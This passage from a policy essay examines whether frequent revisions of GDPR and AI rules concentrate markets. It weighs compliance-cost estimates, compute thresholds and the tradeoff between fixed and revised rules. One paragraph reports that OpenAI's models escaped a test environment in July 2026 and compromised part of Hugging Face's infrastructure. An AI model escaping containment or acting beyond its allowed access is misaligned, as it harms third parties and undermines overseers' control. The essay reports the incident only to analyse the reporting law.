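Frey and Presidente measured exposure to the GDPR by industry, so a firm that never sold in Europe counts as exposed if its industry did. They excluded EU companies, the firms at the centre of the law, to avoid confusing its effects with those of other European shocks such as Brexit. Their database also overrepresents large, old and productive companies. Even the "smaller" companies in it have at least one patent and are probably bigger than a typical start-up. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the link is necessarily causal.

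### Apps and start-ups

If rules mainly deter people from starting firms, studies of existing firms will miss most of the effect. In a 2022 working paper, *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that the law led apps to leave Google's app store and that fewer new ones entered. The argument about concentration predicts this pattern, but one company can have dozens of apps, and anyone can leave an app in the store for years without maintaining it. If many of the apps that left had few users, the market could lose a large share of its products while hardly becoming more concentrated. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because some of the apps that were never released might have become serious rivals to established ones.

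Jia, Jin and Wagman studied venture capital and other early investment in technology firms in a 2021 article. Investment in EU firms fell after the GDPR, and the size of the fall varied with how strict the national regulator was, which makes a general European downturn a less likely cause. But the study covers only the short run, and investors who were waiting to see how regulators would apply the law may have returned later. If some investors moved their money to American start-ups instead, comparing the two regions would also overstate the loss, because the same shift would have raised the American figures.

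Garrett Johnson, who led the study of website vendors, also reviewed the wider literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson 2023) and found that economists have mostly documented harm to firms. His updated review (Johnson 2024) adds that venture funding fell most for businesses that depend on data, and that the GDPR sped up firms' exit and slowed entry. Most of these studies had trouble finding unaffected firms to compare against, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

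### Three mechanisms

The GDPR could have favoured large companies because of compliance costs, because customers prefer well-known suppliers, or because large companies obtain consent more easily. The argument that rule changes concentrate markets by costing small firms more relies only on compliance costs.

The studies of profits and cloud use support the compliance-cost explanation, as do interviews. For *It may be a pain in the backside but*, Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021) interviewed 14 executives at six companies in the UK and Ireland. The small businesses described the GDPR as excessive and overwhelming, although some companies used their compliance to show they were trustworthy. Facebook, by contrast, reportedly hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law, according to *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, a VoxEU column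 on the profits research.

Compliance cost does little to explain why the market for website vendors became more concentrated in May 2018. If the cost had driven small vendors out, they should have disappeared from the data, but nearly all of them stayed in business and lost customers. The largest vendor that disappeared in the first week had served only 78 of more than 26,000 websites.

Websites' own choices explain the vendor data better. Under the GDPR a website may share responsibility for what its vendors do with personal data, and it can rarely inspect their systems. Keeping a well-known vendor and dropping an obscure one is an easy way to reduce the risk. In 2018 websites overwhelmingly kept Google and Facebook, even though this meant additional work because neither company had joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent choices.

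The size of the possible fine seems to have influenced these decisions too. Websites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with a large share. Both faced fines based on their worldwide revenue, but the sites with few EU visitors had less to lose by using fewer vendors for those visitors. This fits a risk-based explanation, although Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that websites may have kept the vendors with the better product.

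Lighter duties would lower compliance costs for small vendors, but they might also make cautious customers, who prefer well-known suppliers, less willing to trust small vendors.

Large companies may also find it easier to obtain consent, a theory Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker set out in 2015, before the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues apply it to Google, which most internet users already know and use. Google can ask a person once for permission covering many services, while a small company has to ask separately and may have only one service to offer in return. Data that stay inside one company also carry less legal risk than data that pass between several.

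Johnson and colleagues tested whether consent drove the rise in concentration. If visitors were more willing to accept familiar vendors, concentration should have risen more at websites with a consent tool than at those without one. It rose by 25 points in both groups. The test reflects conditions in 2018, when most consent notices did not list vendors on the first screen and many sites contacted vendors before visitors had agreed. Under strict enforcement, visitors' decisions would have mattered more and the result might have been different.

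Frequent revision affects these mechanisms differently. A firm pays compliance costs again whenever it has to adapt. If a revision makes customers review their contracts, they may again move to well-known suppliers, even if the revision costs the suppliers very little. The advantage in obtaining consent depends on what the rule requires and would be much the same however often legislators changed it.

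### One large reform and many small ones

The GDPR was a single reform with two years' notice. It permanently increased firms' duties, which raised their standing costs, and also imposed a one-time adjustment cost of preparing to comply. One way to separate the two is by how long their effects lasted, since only the adjustment cost should fade.

By this test, the fall in profits looks like an adjustment cost. It tapered off about a year after the law began to apply, and the additional spending did not appear among firms' regular operating expenses. Frey and Presidente interpret much of that spending as one-off investment in new technology and processes. The fall in data storage looks like a standing cost, because EU firms were still storing much less two years later. The vendor data are ambiguous, since either weak enforcement or successful adaptation could produce the rebound.

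If the profit estimate is right, firms that face a major reform every five years would have about four normal years in between, while those that face one every year would never fully recover. But this goes beyond the evidence, because a typical amendment to an AI law is much smaller than the GDPR, and firms that have already built a compliance system may adapt to the next change more cheaply. An amendment with nine days' notice may also cost more than one with two years' notice.

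Later changes in how the GDPR is applied would make a better test, since regulators and courts have repeatedly altered what the law means in practice without rewriting it. Johnson and colleagues made a start on such a test by continuing their scans in 2020 and 2021, when two events put pressure on websites to review their vendors. In autumn 2020 websites adopted a new version of the advertising industry's consent standard, which was incompatible with the old one. On 1 April 2021 the French data protection authority began enforcing its new cookie rules.

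| Event | Period measured | Fall in vendors per site | HHI before | Rise in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR applies, 2018 | 1 week | 14.9% | 146 | 25 points |
| New industry standard, 2020 | Under 3 months | 7.1% | 162 | 24 points |
| French deadline, 2021 | 4 weeks | 3.6% | 179 | 11 points |

Concentration rose each time, and each rise started from a higher level than the last. The index stayed roughly flat for at least a couple of months after the French deadline, whereas in 2018 the average number of vendors per site recovered more than half of its fall within three months. Among the GDPR studies, this is the closest to evidence that repeated changes push a market step by step towards its largest firms.

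There are good reasons not to rely on this evidence. Vendor use was already falling in early 2020, before either event, so another trend was already reducing it. The industry standard was not a change in the law, and Google's decision to join it for the first time may have affected the results. The French authority had fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million a few months before its deadline, so it is hard to separate the effect of new rules from that of tougher enforcement.

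Both events also pushed websites towards fewer vendors, so they are evidence about rules that become stricter in several steps. To find out whether change itself concentrates a market, economists would need to include revisions that relax or merely rearrange the duties. If churn is the cause, concentration should rise after those revisions too.

Many of the largest vendors are based in the United States, so the July 2020 court ruling that struck down Privacy Shield would be a natural case to study. In the scans by Johnson and colleagues, vendor use was flat from April 2020 until the new industry standard arrived, so websites do not seem to have dropped vendors in large numbers after the ruling. But the economists did not examine the ruling separately, and many companies could use other legal grounds for sending data across the Atlantic.

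None of these GDPR studies estimates the combined effect of the series of changes made by later guidance and court rulings. Because national authorities issue guidance at different times, a researcher could compare websites in a country whose rules had just changed with similar websites in a country whose rules had not. Johnson and colleagues could not do this for the French deadline, because they scanned every website as a visitor from France.

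## Which AI companies would bear the cost of changing rules

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not start until December 2027, so economists cannot yet measure their effect on the market as they did with the GDPR. The evidence for AI is mostly forecasts. The two figures that critics quote most, €400,000 per system and 17 per cent of a system's cost, come from one study that predates the final law by three years.

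How much a rule change costs a company depends on the company's place in the market. The market includes frontier developers and mid-sized developers, which train smaller models and in many cases publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that others can run them. Start-ups build products on models they rent or download, and deployers use those products in their own work.

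Some of these markets were concentrated before any AI rule could have had an effect. In *AI: A chance for early regulation to avoid the mistakes of the past?*, the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) reflects on a discussion among competition specialists. It describes the supply of AI hardware as concentrated and the markets for AI software as not, though some software markets may tip towards a single firm if network effects or economies of scale are strong. EU enforcement began in August 2026, but American chatbots already took more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic in 2025, according to Nagrath (2026) in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*.

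### Which rules reach which companies

The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover every company that supplies one there. As Nagrath summarises them, a provider must document the model, summarise its training data, respect copyright law and inform the companies that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Twelve developers have probably passed that threshold, seven of them American and one European. The Omnibus did not change these rules, and ACT complains that its members who build on general-purpose models got no extra time.

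California and New York use a higher compute threshold and add a test of revenue.

| Place | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 training operations | Stricter duties for the model's provider |
| EU | Under 750 staff, and turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million | Simpler documentation, lighter quality management, priority in official test environments, tailored caps on fines |
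| California, since January 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations | Basic duties as a "frontier developer" |
| California, since January 2026 | The same, plus yearly revenue above $500 million | Additional duties as a "large frontier developer" |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same two tests as California | The same two levels of duty |

The EU's relief for smaller firms used to cover only small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff. The Omnibus extended it to the larger "small mid-cap" firms in the table. The EU explains in the amendment's preamble that a growing company should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. But a company with 700 staff now gets the same relief as one with 15, so the relief does little to help the smaller company compete with the larger one.

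Frontier developers have seen the most abrupt changes in the United States, where the federal government intervened against individual companies. New York has also amended its AI law, the RAISE Act, before it takes effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, says the main duty of large frontier developers is to write and publish safety protocols.

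More changes could follow without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator now has broad power to make rules under the act. That power matters little to smaller companies because few of them train models large enough for the act to cover and, as Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, the act does not regulate deployers as a separate class.

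Changes to the EU's high-risk rules affect start-ups and deployers, since these rules depend on what a system does rather than how much computing went into it. Legislators have already moved the deadline, and the technical standards that turn the general duties into instructions are still coming out. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts about 35 planned standards and estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to implement one. Few suppliers will need all 35, but a company with fifteen staff may have to implement them one at a time, while a large company can work on several at once.

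The high-risk rules also contain a grandfathering clause. Orrick explains that hiring software and other listed systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the new duties only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore postpone the cost of compliance, unlike one that launches a month later. The Omnibus moved the date back, which gave sellers sixteen more months to launch products covered by the clause. Incumbents of any size benefit, but only while they leave their products largely unchanged.

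### Where the 17 per cent comes from

The research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, produced both figures for the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements* (2021). They imagined an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and listed the work needed to meet five sets of requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Using the German government's standard times for such tasks, they estimated that the work would take 343 hours and cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a specialist's time, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for data. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

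That figure assumes a company that does none of this work already. When the researchers deducted what firms would do anyway, the cost fell to €18,629, or 11 per cent. But experts at their workshop thought €32 an hour was too low. If staff cost twice as much, the 17 per cent would rise to 31 per cent. The percentage also compares a yearly cost with a one-time development cost, so it is hard to interpret for a product sold for years.

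The argument about concentration depends most on the assumption that compliance costs grow in proportion to the value of the system. The researchers treated a system worth €340,000 as two units, with twice the compliance cost. This is an exponent of 1 in the formula for how costs grow with size, so every firm pays the same share of its system's value. People cite the 17 per cent as evidence that the Act favours large firms, but it cannot show this because the calculation assumes equal shares.

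### Where the €400,000 comes from

The separate €400,000 figure covers the cost of building a quality management system and having outsiders certify it. A quality management system is a company's set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The researchers interviewed Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop thought the estimates were the most realistic.

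| First-year cost for a firm with 100 staff and no quality system | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up and auditing information security | €62,550 |
| Training and general documentation | €4,800 |
| Documentation and outside review of the product | €13,000–37,500 |
| Yearly audit and a full-time person to maintain the system | €71,400 |
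| Total | €264,400–401,450 |

Only €13,000 to €37,500 of this belongs to the product, so "€400,000 a system" is wrong for any company that sells more than one. A company that already has a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 in one-off costs instead of €193,000 to €330,050. (The summary table in the study has these two column headings the wrong way round, while its text is correct.)

Here the researchers assumed that about half of the set-up and audit costs are the same for every firm and the rest grow with staff, while the yearly €71,400 is entirely fixed. On these assumptions, a company with 15 employees pays €182,000 to €260,000, roughly two thirds of what a company with 100 employees pays, so cost grows with headcount to the power of about 0.2. The study's two famous numbers therefore rest on opposite assumptions about firm size, neither of which the researchers measured.

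### How the figures spread

Mueller brought both numbers to a wide audience in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The €31 billion matches 17 per cent of the study's higher forecast for all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, about €182 billion. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study's researchers assumed were 10 per cent of the total. On that assumption, the study's higher cost forecast for the same five years is about €4.4 billion, including certification.

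CEPS was less convincing about the €400,000. It suggested that the think tank had added the yearly cost to the one-off cost, but the study also adds the two and reports the total. The main problem with the press release is that it applies the top of the range to a "typical" small firm that *deploys* a high-risk system, when the duty to have a quality system falls on the supplier. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defends including the quality system. Commission staff reply that most companies making AI systems already have one and that counting it would be "misleading". That may be true of a medical device maker, but a fifteen-person software start-up is less likely to have a certified quality system.

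*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* later repeated both numbers as upper estimates. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, calculate costs for small firms by reworking the same study, so their estimate is not independent support. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an advocacy article, gives €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers, plus up to €150,000 a year. The article's lower figure is about the same as the study's upper figure for a firm of that size, €319,000, which already includes the first year's running costs.

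### What a small supplier would pay

The fifteen-person seller of hiring software has revenue of €2 million, so first-year costs of €182,000 to €260,000 would take 9 to 13 per cent of it. The Act lets suppliers of hiring software assess their own systems, though, and without outside audits and reviews the costs fall to about €134,000 to €191,000, or 7 to 10 per cent. Lighter quality-management rules for small firms should reduce them further, since the quality system is the largest item. For the rival with revenue of €1 billion, even €401,450 is only 0.04 per cent. These forecasts easily support the premise that compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, but almost all of the costs come from starting to comply and from ongoing compliance, not from changes to the rules.

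The same study roughly estimates the cost of adjusting to a new regulation. A company with 100 staff that already has a quality system would spend €9,550: €5,280 to interpret the regulation and update its procedures, about €1,070 for training and €3,200 for documentation. If the fifteen-person company paid the same, each revision would cost it about 0.5 per cent of revenue. The full-time person who maintains the system costs €62,400 a year, more than six such revisions, and already follows new versions of the standards as part of the job. By these numbers, cutting the cost of maintaining the system would help the small firm far more than cutting the number of revisions.

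If a revision required a new outside audit, the audit of the quality system alone would cost €32,550 to €65,100, several times as much as the in-house work. ACT warns that the EU has too few bodies qualified to assess high-risk products, so a company might also have to wait for an appointment. The researchers left out the cost of a delayed launch, which could be the largest cost for a start-up with a single product.

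### The frontier

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a stricter draft of the Act would have cost developers of general-purpose models. The non-profit, which favoured strict rules, assumed San Francisco salaries, a team of five working for at least three months on extra tests, outside evaluation, and a quality system.

| Training operations | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
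|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, but compliance cost does not even double. Compliance therefore takes a larger share of investment for smaller models, consistent with the argument, although the highest share is still just over 1 per cent. The investment column includes buying the chips outright, which makes the shares look small. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at only about $100 million. Against that figure, the share in the bottom row would rise to between 1 and 2 per cent.

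Frontier models have since become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Accelerator chips make up roughly half to two thirds of development cost, and research staff a quarter to a half. If the true compliance cost were ten times the Future Society's estimate, and rules changed so drastically that a developer had to redo all of the work four times a year, the bill would be about €56 million, or 11 per cent of a €500 million programme. That would be a nuisance for a company able to raise €500 million, but it would hardly explain why another company could not raise that much.

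Entry was also hard before binding rules existed. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the most expensive training run in 2017 cost $600,000 and that the leading models of 2024 cost more than $100 million. It calls such sums prohibitive for most firms. At the time, American developers faced little more than reporting requirements that no existing model triggered. Compliance paperwork is therefore very unlikely to explain why so few companies work at the frontier.

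Large companies also face a cost that small ones do not. The Act sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, up to 7 per cent for the worst violations. Nagrath puts Microsoft's 2025 financial year revenue at $281.7 billion and its projected annual AI revenue at $13 billion. A 7 per cent fine would be about $19.7 billion, more than a year of that projected AI revenue. Ordinary violations carry lower maximums, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. Still, a company with a large unrelated business has more to lose from misreading an amendment than a start-up that sells only AI.

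Rules could matter more at the frontier by delaying models. If a developer spends $1 billion on a model and expects to earn it back in the twelve months before a better one replaces it, a month's delay costs about $83 million, about fifty times the Future Society's estimate for the largest models. The export controls of June 2026 imposed that kind of cost on Anthropic without any compliance paperwork. If developers needed permission before training or release, as *Certified Safe* proposes, waiting would become the main expense, and frequent changes to the tests could lengthen the wait. Companies with other income would suffer least.

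### Mid-sized and open-weight developers

Companies just above a compute threshold may have more reason to worry than the leaders. If training cost is proportional to compute, and 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold costs about $10 million to train. The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model of that size costs nearly €1 million, or about a tenth of the training cost. Compliance would be a smaller share of the developer's whole budget, which also includes researchers' pay, but that share would still be many times a frontier lab's.

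Leaving the threshold unchanged makes this worse over time and favours the largest companies, because more companies can afford 10^25 operations as chips improve. The Future Society knew of two developers above the threshold in late 2023, and Nagrath counted twelve in September 2026. The Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act. That rule change would impose some cost on everyone who has to read it, but it would remove the strictest duties from the smallest developers now subject to them.

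Companies that release their models under open-source licences are exempt from some of the EU's duties, but the exemption for general-purpose models ends at the same 10^25 threshold. An open-weight developer that crosses it must meet the testing and reporting duties, usually without the income that a closed developer earns from selling access.

Companies that adapt another company's model would bear less of the cost. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes that further training should create new duties only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original model's compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much further training would cost over $15 million, which only large organisations could afford. If regulators adopt this threshold, a start-up that adapts a frontier model for lawyers or nurses can ignore most changes to the rules for model developers.

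### Start-ups and deployers that rely on a large supplier

Start-ups and deployers can also hand part of the work to their supplier. Providers of general-purpose models must already supply documentation to companies that build on them, and a business customer can ask for contract terms that make the supplier responsible for future changes. This is a real saving for a deployer with ten staff. The European Commission study likewise assumed that costs would pass down the chain and be shared among developers, deployers and end users.

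The effect on competition among suppliers may be the opposite, because cautious customers tend to choose well-known suppliers, as websites did after the GDPR. Computer Weekly's *Red tape or responsible tech?* (2026) reports that suppliers of government technology in the UK and Europe are redesigning products and absorbing rising compliance costs. It raises the question of whether this will leave only a few well-resourced incumbents, but there is no count of suppliers to answer it.

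The Omnibus may have added a smaller advantage for companies that own both the model and the product. As Orrick explains, the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. That provider can take questions about a revised rule to one office. An independent start-up that builds a similar product on another company's model generally answers to national authorities, which may interpret the same amendment differently. But the AI Office has also gained clearer powers to inspect the companies it supervises.

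*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how reliance on a supplier can weaken oversight. A vendor decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. A deployer then adopts the system and decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the deployer can act on what it finds, for example by claiming compensation or leaving, and high switching costs weaken its threat to do so. The deployer therefore monitors less, regulators receive less evidence, and the vendor does the visible paperwork but spends less on preventing harm.

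In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.37 when switching is very costly and nobody audits the vendor independently. It falls to 0.27 when switching is much cheaper, and to zero when independent audits are added. The parameters are invented, so only the direction of these changes matters. If frequent revisions push small deployers to leave compliance to one large vendor, the deployers save money on each change but become more dependent on that vendor, and each set of documents tied to its system makes leaving harder.

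### Tools and services that make compliance cheaper

The discussion so far assumes that each company reads and applies new rules itself. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* predicts that software will take over much of this work, and that cheaper compliance will remove a barrier to entry. The paper sketches two components. An "Inspector" continuously checks an AI system against the law and reports which dataset or document breaks which provision. A "Mechanic" then fixes the problem, for instance by filtering the data or retraining the model, and requests a new inspection.

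Setting up the quality system, writing the documentation and maintaining both account for about €256,000, or 64 per cent, of the top estimate of €401,450, and such tools could plausibly do much of that work. Outside audits and reviews, which a company cannot automate, account for about 28 per cent. Suppliers that assess themselves, such as the hiring company, would therefore gain most. If a €15,000 subscription replaced the full-time person at €62,400, the company would save more than 2 per cent of its revenue every year.

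The full version is still a proposal. The paper sets out design goals and a plan for testing whether a tool meets them. It describes a central piece as an open problem: verifying information about data from an untrusted third party. A start-up that downloads its model and buys its data has that problem. If the Inspector wrongly passes a system, the company may face a penalty, which could ruin a small firm that had no lawyer to check the result.

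Simple help, such as official templates, doesn't require this technology. ACT has asked for templates and practical tools and says that the Omnibus mostly changed the legal text. If governments or independent vendors provide the tools, a revision could cost a small company little more than a software update. If the large model suppliers provide them within their platforms, the company would still save money, but it would be buying compliance from a firm it already depends on.

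### What researchers have not measured

Every AI cost figure above is a forecast. None comes from comparing companies before and after an AI rule changed, and none estimates how revisions affect the number of new firms, the money they raise or how concentrated their market is. Nobody could have done either for the high-risk rules, since companies do not yet have to comply with them. The case that frequent AI rule changes concentrate the market therefore rests on forecasts about AI and on measurements from banking and privacy law, neither of which isolates the cost of revision.

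The EU's high-risk list includes uses of AI in hiring, education and credit scoring but leaves out many similar products, such as software for writing advertisements. Researchers could start with the Omnibus by comparing investment in the two groups before and after November 2025, when the Commission proposed moving the deadline, and again after July 2026, when the change became law. But the Omnibus lightened the duties as well as changing them, so investment in hiring software might rise because of the lighter duties, which would hide the cost of adapting.

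## Fixed rules and better-designed revisions as alternatives

Critics who say that frequent revision favours large firms usually do not name the alternative they are comparing it with. A rule that never changes spares firms the cost of adjusting, but they have to keep following it as it becomes outdated. Schrepel responds that outdated rules also cost firms money, and that lawmakers can protect small firms with exemptions, simpler templates and longer transition periods. He adds that officials can use revision procedures to relax rules, which he thinks helps small firms most because unnecessary duties burden them most.

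### What an outdated rule costs

Schrepel gives the example of a drug company that follows an old safety protocol. The company spends money on steps that no longer help and spends too little on risks that researchers have discovered since it was written. It cannot tell which parts of the protocol inspectors will still enforce, and regulators may eventually update the rule by penalising someone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from LawAI, a think tank on AI law, examines whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The obstacle was the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers serious harm to property. Property in this context seems to mean physical objects, and nothing physical broke. The definition suits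 AI systems better than the models behind them, and the Commission works around the mismatch in its guidelines. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. The next company in this position will have to read the guidelines as well as the Act, even though the legal text has stayed the same.

Schrepel gives no figures for the cost of obsolescence, but a rough calculation shows how the balance could work. Suppose that each revision costs a firm A, and that a rule left alone costs it d more each year than the year before. If legislators revise the rule every T years, the firm's average yearly cost is

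A/T + dT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2A/d). Take the company with $5 million in revenue, for which a revision costs $400,000, and let d be $50,000, or 1 per cent of revenue. Its best interval is four years, at $200,000 a year. Yearly revision would cost it $425,000 a year. A rule that nobody touched for a decade would cost $250,000 a year on average, so the fixed rule beats yearly revision and loses to revision every four years.

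Large firms would prefer more frequent revision. If obsolescence also costs the company with $5 billion in revenue 1 per cent of revenue, d is $50 million. Even if each revision costs it $12.6 million, its best interval between revisions is about eight and a half months. A regulator who minimised the industry's total cost would revise at close to the pace that suits the largest firms. Schrepel can therefore be right that obsolete rules are expensive, even if small firms lose from frequent revision.

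### A threshold that nobody updates

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of a fixed rule that bears harder on small firms as it ages. Suppose a developer now trains its models with 1/k of the threshold amount, and its training compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years it uses gᵗ/k of the threshold, so it crosses when gᵗ = k:

t = ln(k)/ln(g)

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of four to five times a year over the past decade. The table adds a slower case, in which a developer's budget stays fixed and only better chips help. This case uses the same paper's estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, and assumes that their price stays the same.

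| Compute used today | Years to cross, g = 1.65 | Years to cross, g = 4 | Years to cross, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the threshold | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1/100 of the threshold | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1/1,000 of the threshold | 13.8 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer at 1 per cent of the threshold reaches it in about three years if it keeps pace with the industry, and in about nine if its budget stays flat. If a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs $10 million to train today, it would cost about $0.8 million after five years of such chip improvements, which is less than the Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model of that size.

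The day after President Biden signed an order requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, Andrew Ng (2023), a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, worried that small companies without large compliance departments would run into the threshold over time. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," he wrote in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023).

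Kumar and Manning estimated how many models that would involve. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed a share for training, and divided it among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. As of April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 operations. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the last. One lab can release many of these models, and the count includes models that nobody offers in the EU. The number of small developers that the EU threshold reaches will therefore be much lower than the forecast number of models.

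A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, without officials revising it. But a developer could not know in advance whether the rule would cover its next model, because that depends on what its largest rival does. One enormous run would also exempt developers whose runs were much smaller, although their models would be no safer than before.

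Revising the threshold would not necessarily help small developers either. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while society's growing ability to cope with AI is a reason to raise it. Mowshowitz replies to Ng that 10^26 operations will produce a more dangerous model every year, so lowering the threshold may become necessary. If it were lowered, small developers would face the stricter duties even sooner than under a fixed threshold.

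Lawmakers who want to spare small firms can avoid the problem by setting thresholds in money instead of compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used both. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill fixed the training-cost threshold at $100 million but let a new state body adjust the compute threshold. A company that never spent $100 million on a model would have stayed exempt however cheap computing became. Similarly, inflation of 3 per cent a year would reduce the real value of the $500 million revenue test in California's current law by only about a quarter in ten years.

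A fixed sum buys more compute each year, so increasingly powerful models fall outside the rule. LawAI, commenting on a draft report to California's government, called updating perhaps the most important element of AI policy, because a law that nobody updates may soon fail to cover the systems it was meant for.

### Whether revisions have gone both ways

In his 2023 statement, Ng also predicted that reporting requirements would grow more burdensome over time. Another critic Mowshowitz quotes called regulation a one-way ratchet and cited the ethics boards that review medical research as an example. Mowshowitz supported the order but agreed that such ratchets are common.

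AI rules have not followed that pattern so far. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The EU's 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties and weakened the one on AI literacy, and New York narrowed its law before it took effect. Other changes tightened the rules, such as the EU's ninth prohibition and the American export controls on Anthropic's models. *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026) describes the June 2026 order as a modest shift away from deregulation. Even Ng judged that order a reasonable compromise, though "a close call", in the newsletter letter *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026).

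This record supports Schrepel less than it appears to. He argues that static law tends to stay strict because relaxing it takes as much legislative effort as passing it, and that adaptive procedures remove this obstacle. But none of the relaxations in Washington, Brussels or New York came through an adaptive procedure, and the Commission has not yet used its power to raise the EU's compute threshold.

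Firms also have to pay to adapt to a relaxed rule before they benefit from it. If adapting costs a company €9,550, as in the Commission's 2021 study, and the relaxed rule saves it €2,000 a year, it needs almost five years to recover the cost, and another amendment may come before then.

### Principles, case-by-case enforcement and no AI law

A legislature could avoid revision by imposing a duty so broad that it never needs amending, such as a duty to take reasonable care that an AI system is safe. The number of changes, n in the cost formula, is then formally zero, but guidance and court rulings keep changing what the duty requires, as they have under the GDPR. This creates uncertainty for all firms under the rule, especially small firms without lawyers, which may spend money on precautions that better-advised rivals know are unnecessary.

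Under case-by-case enforcement, authorities apply general law after something has gone wrong. EU competition law works largely this way, and Schrepel sees an advantage in it because each judgment adds evidence about a practice and its remedy, whereas duties that apply in advance prevent some of those cases and the evidence they would produce. The first defendant bears the costs of its case, and its competitors can learn from the judgment for free. A small firm has few ongoing compliance costs under this system and is unlikely to be the first target, but one lawsuit could put it out of business. The people harmed before the first case also bear part of the uncertainty.

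Officials can also decide case by case before a product comes out. The June 2026 order encourages developers to work with the government in choosing "trusted partners" that get early access to new models. The law firm Fenwick's note *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says that nobody has yet defined the criteria for choosing them. A start-up that builds on frontier models may get access months after a better-connected competitor, even though the order places no duties on the start-up.

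Having no AI-specific rules would not guarantee stability either. General laws on product safety, discrimination and privacy would still apply, and judges would decide how they apply to AI. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have passed their own AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Executive Order Carries Benefits for Providers, Users* argues that keeping up with 50 regulatory schemes is costly, especially for start-ups, and that templates cannot easily cover all the variations. The December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with onerous ones. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn that the order may itself disrupt innovation, because firms cannot be sure which state laws will survive. They recommend stable national laws.

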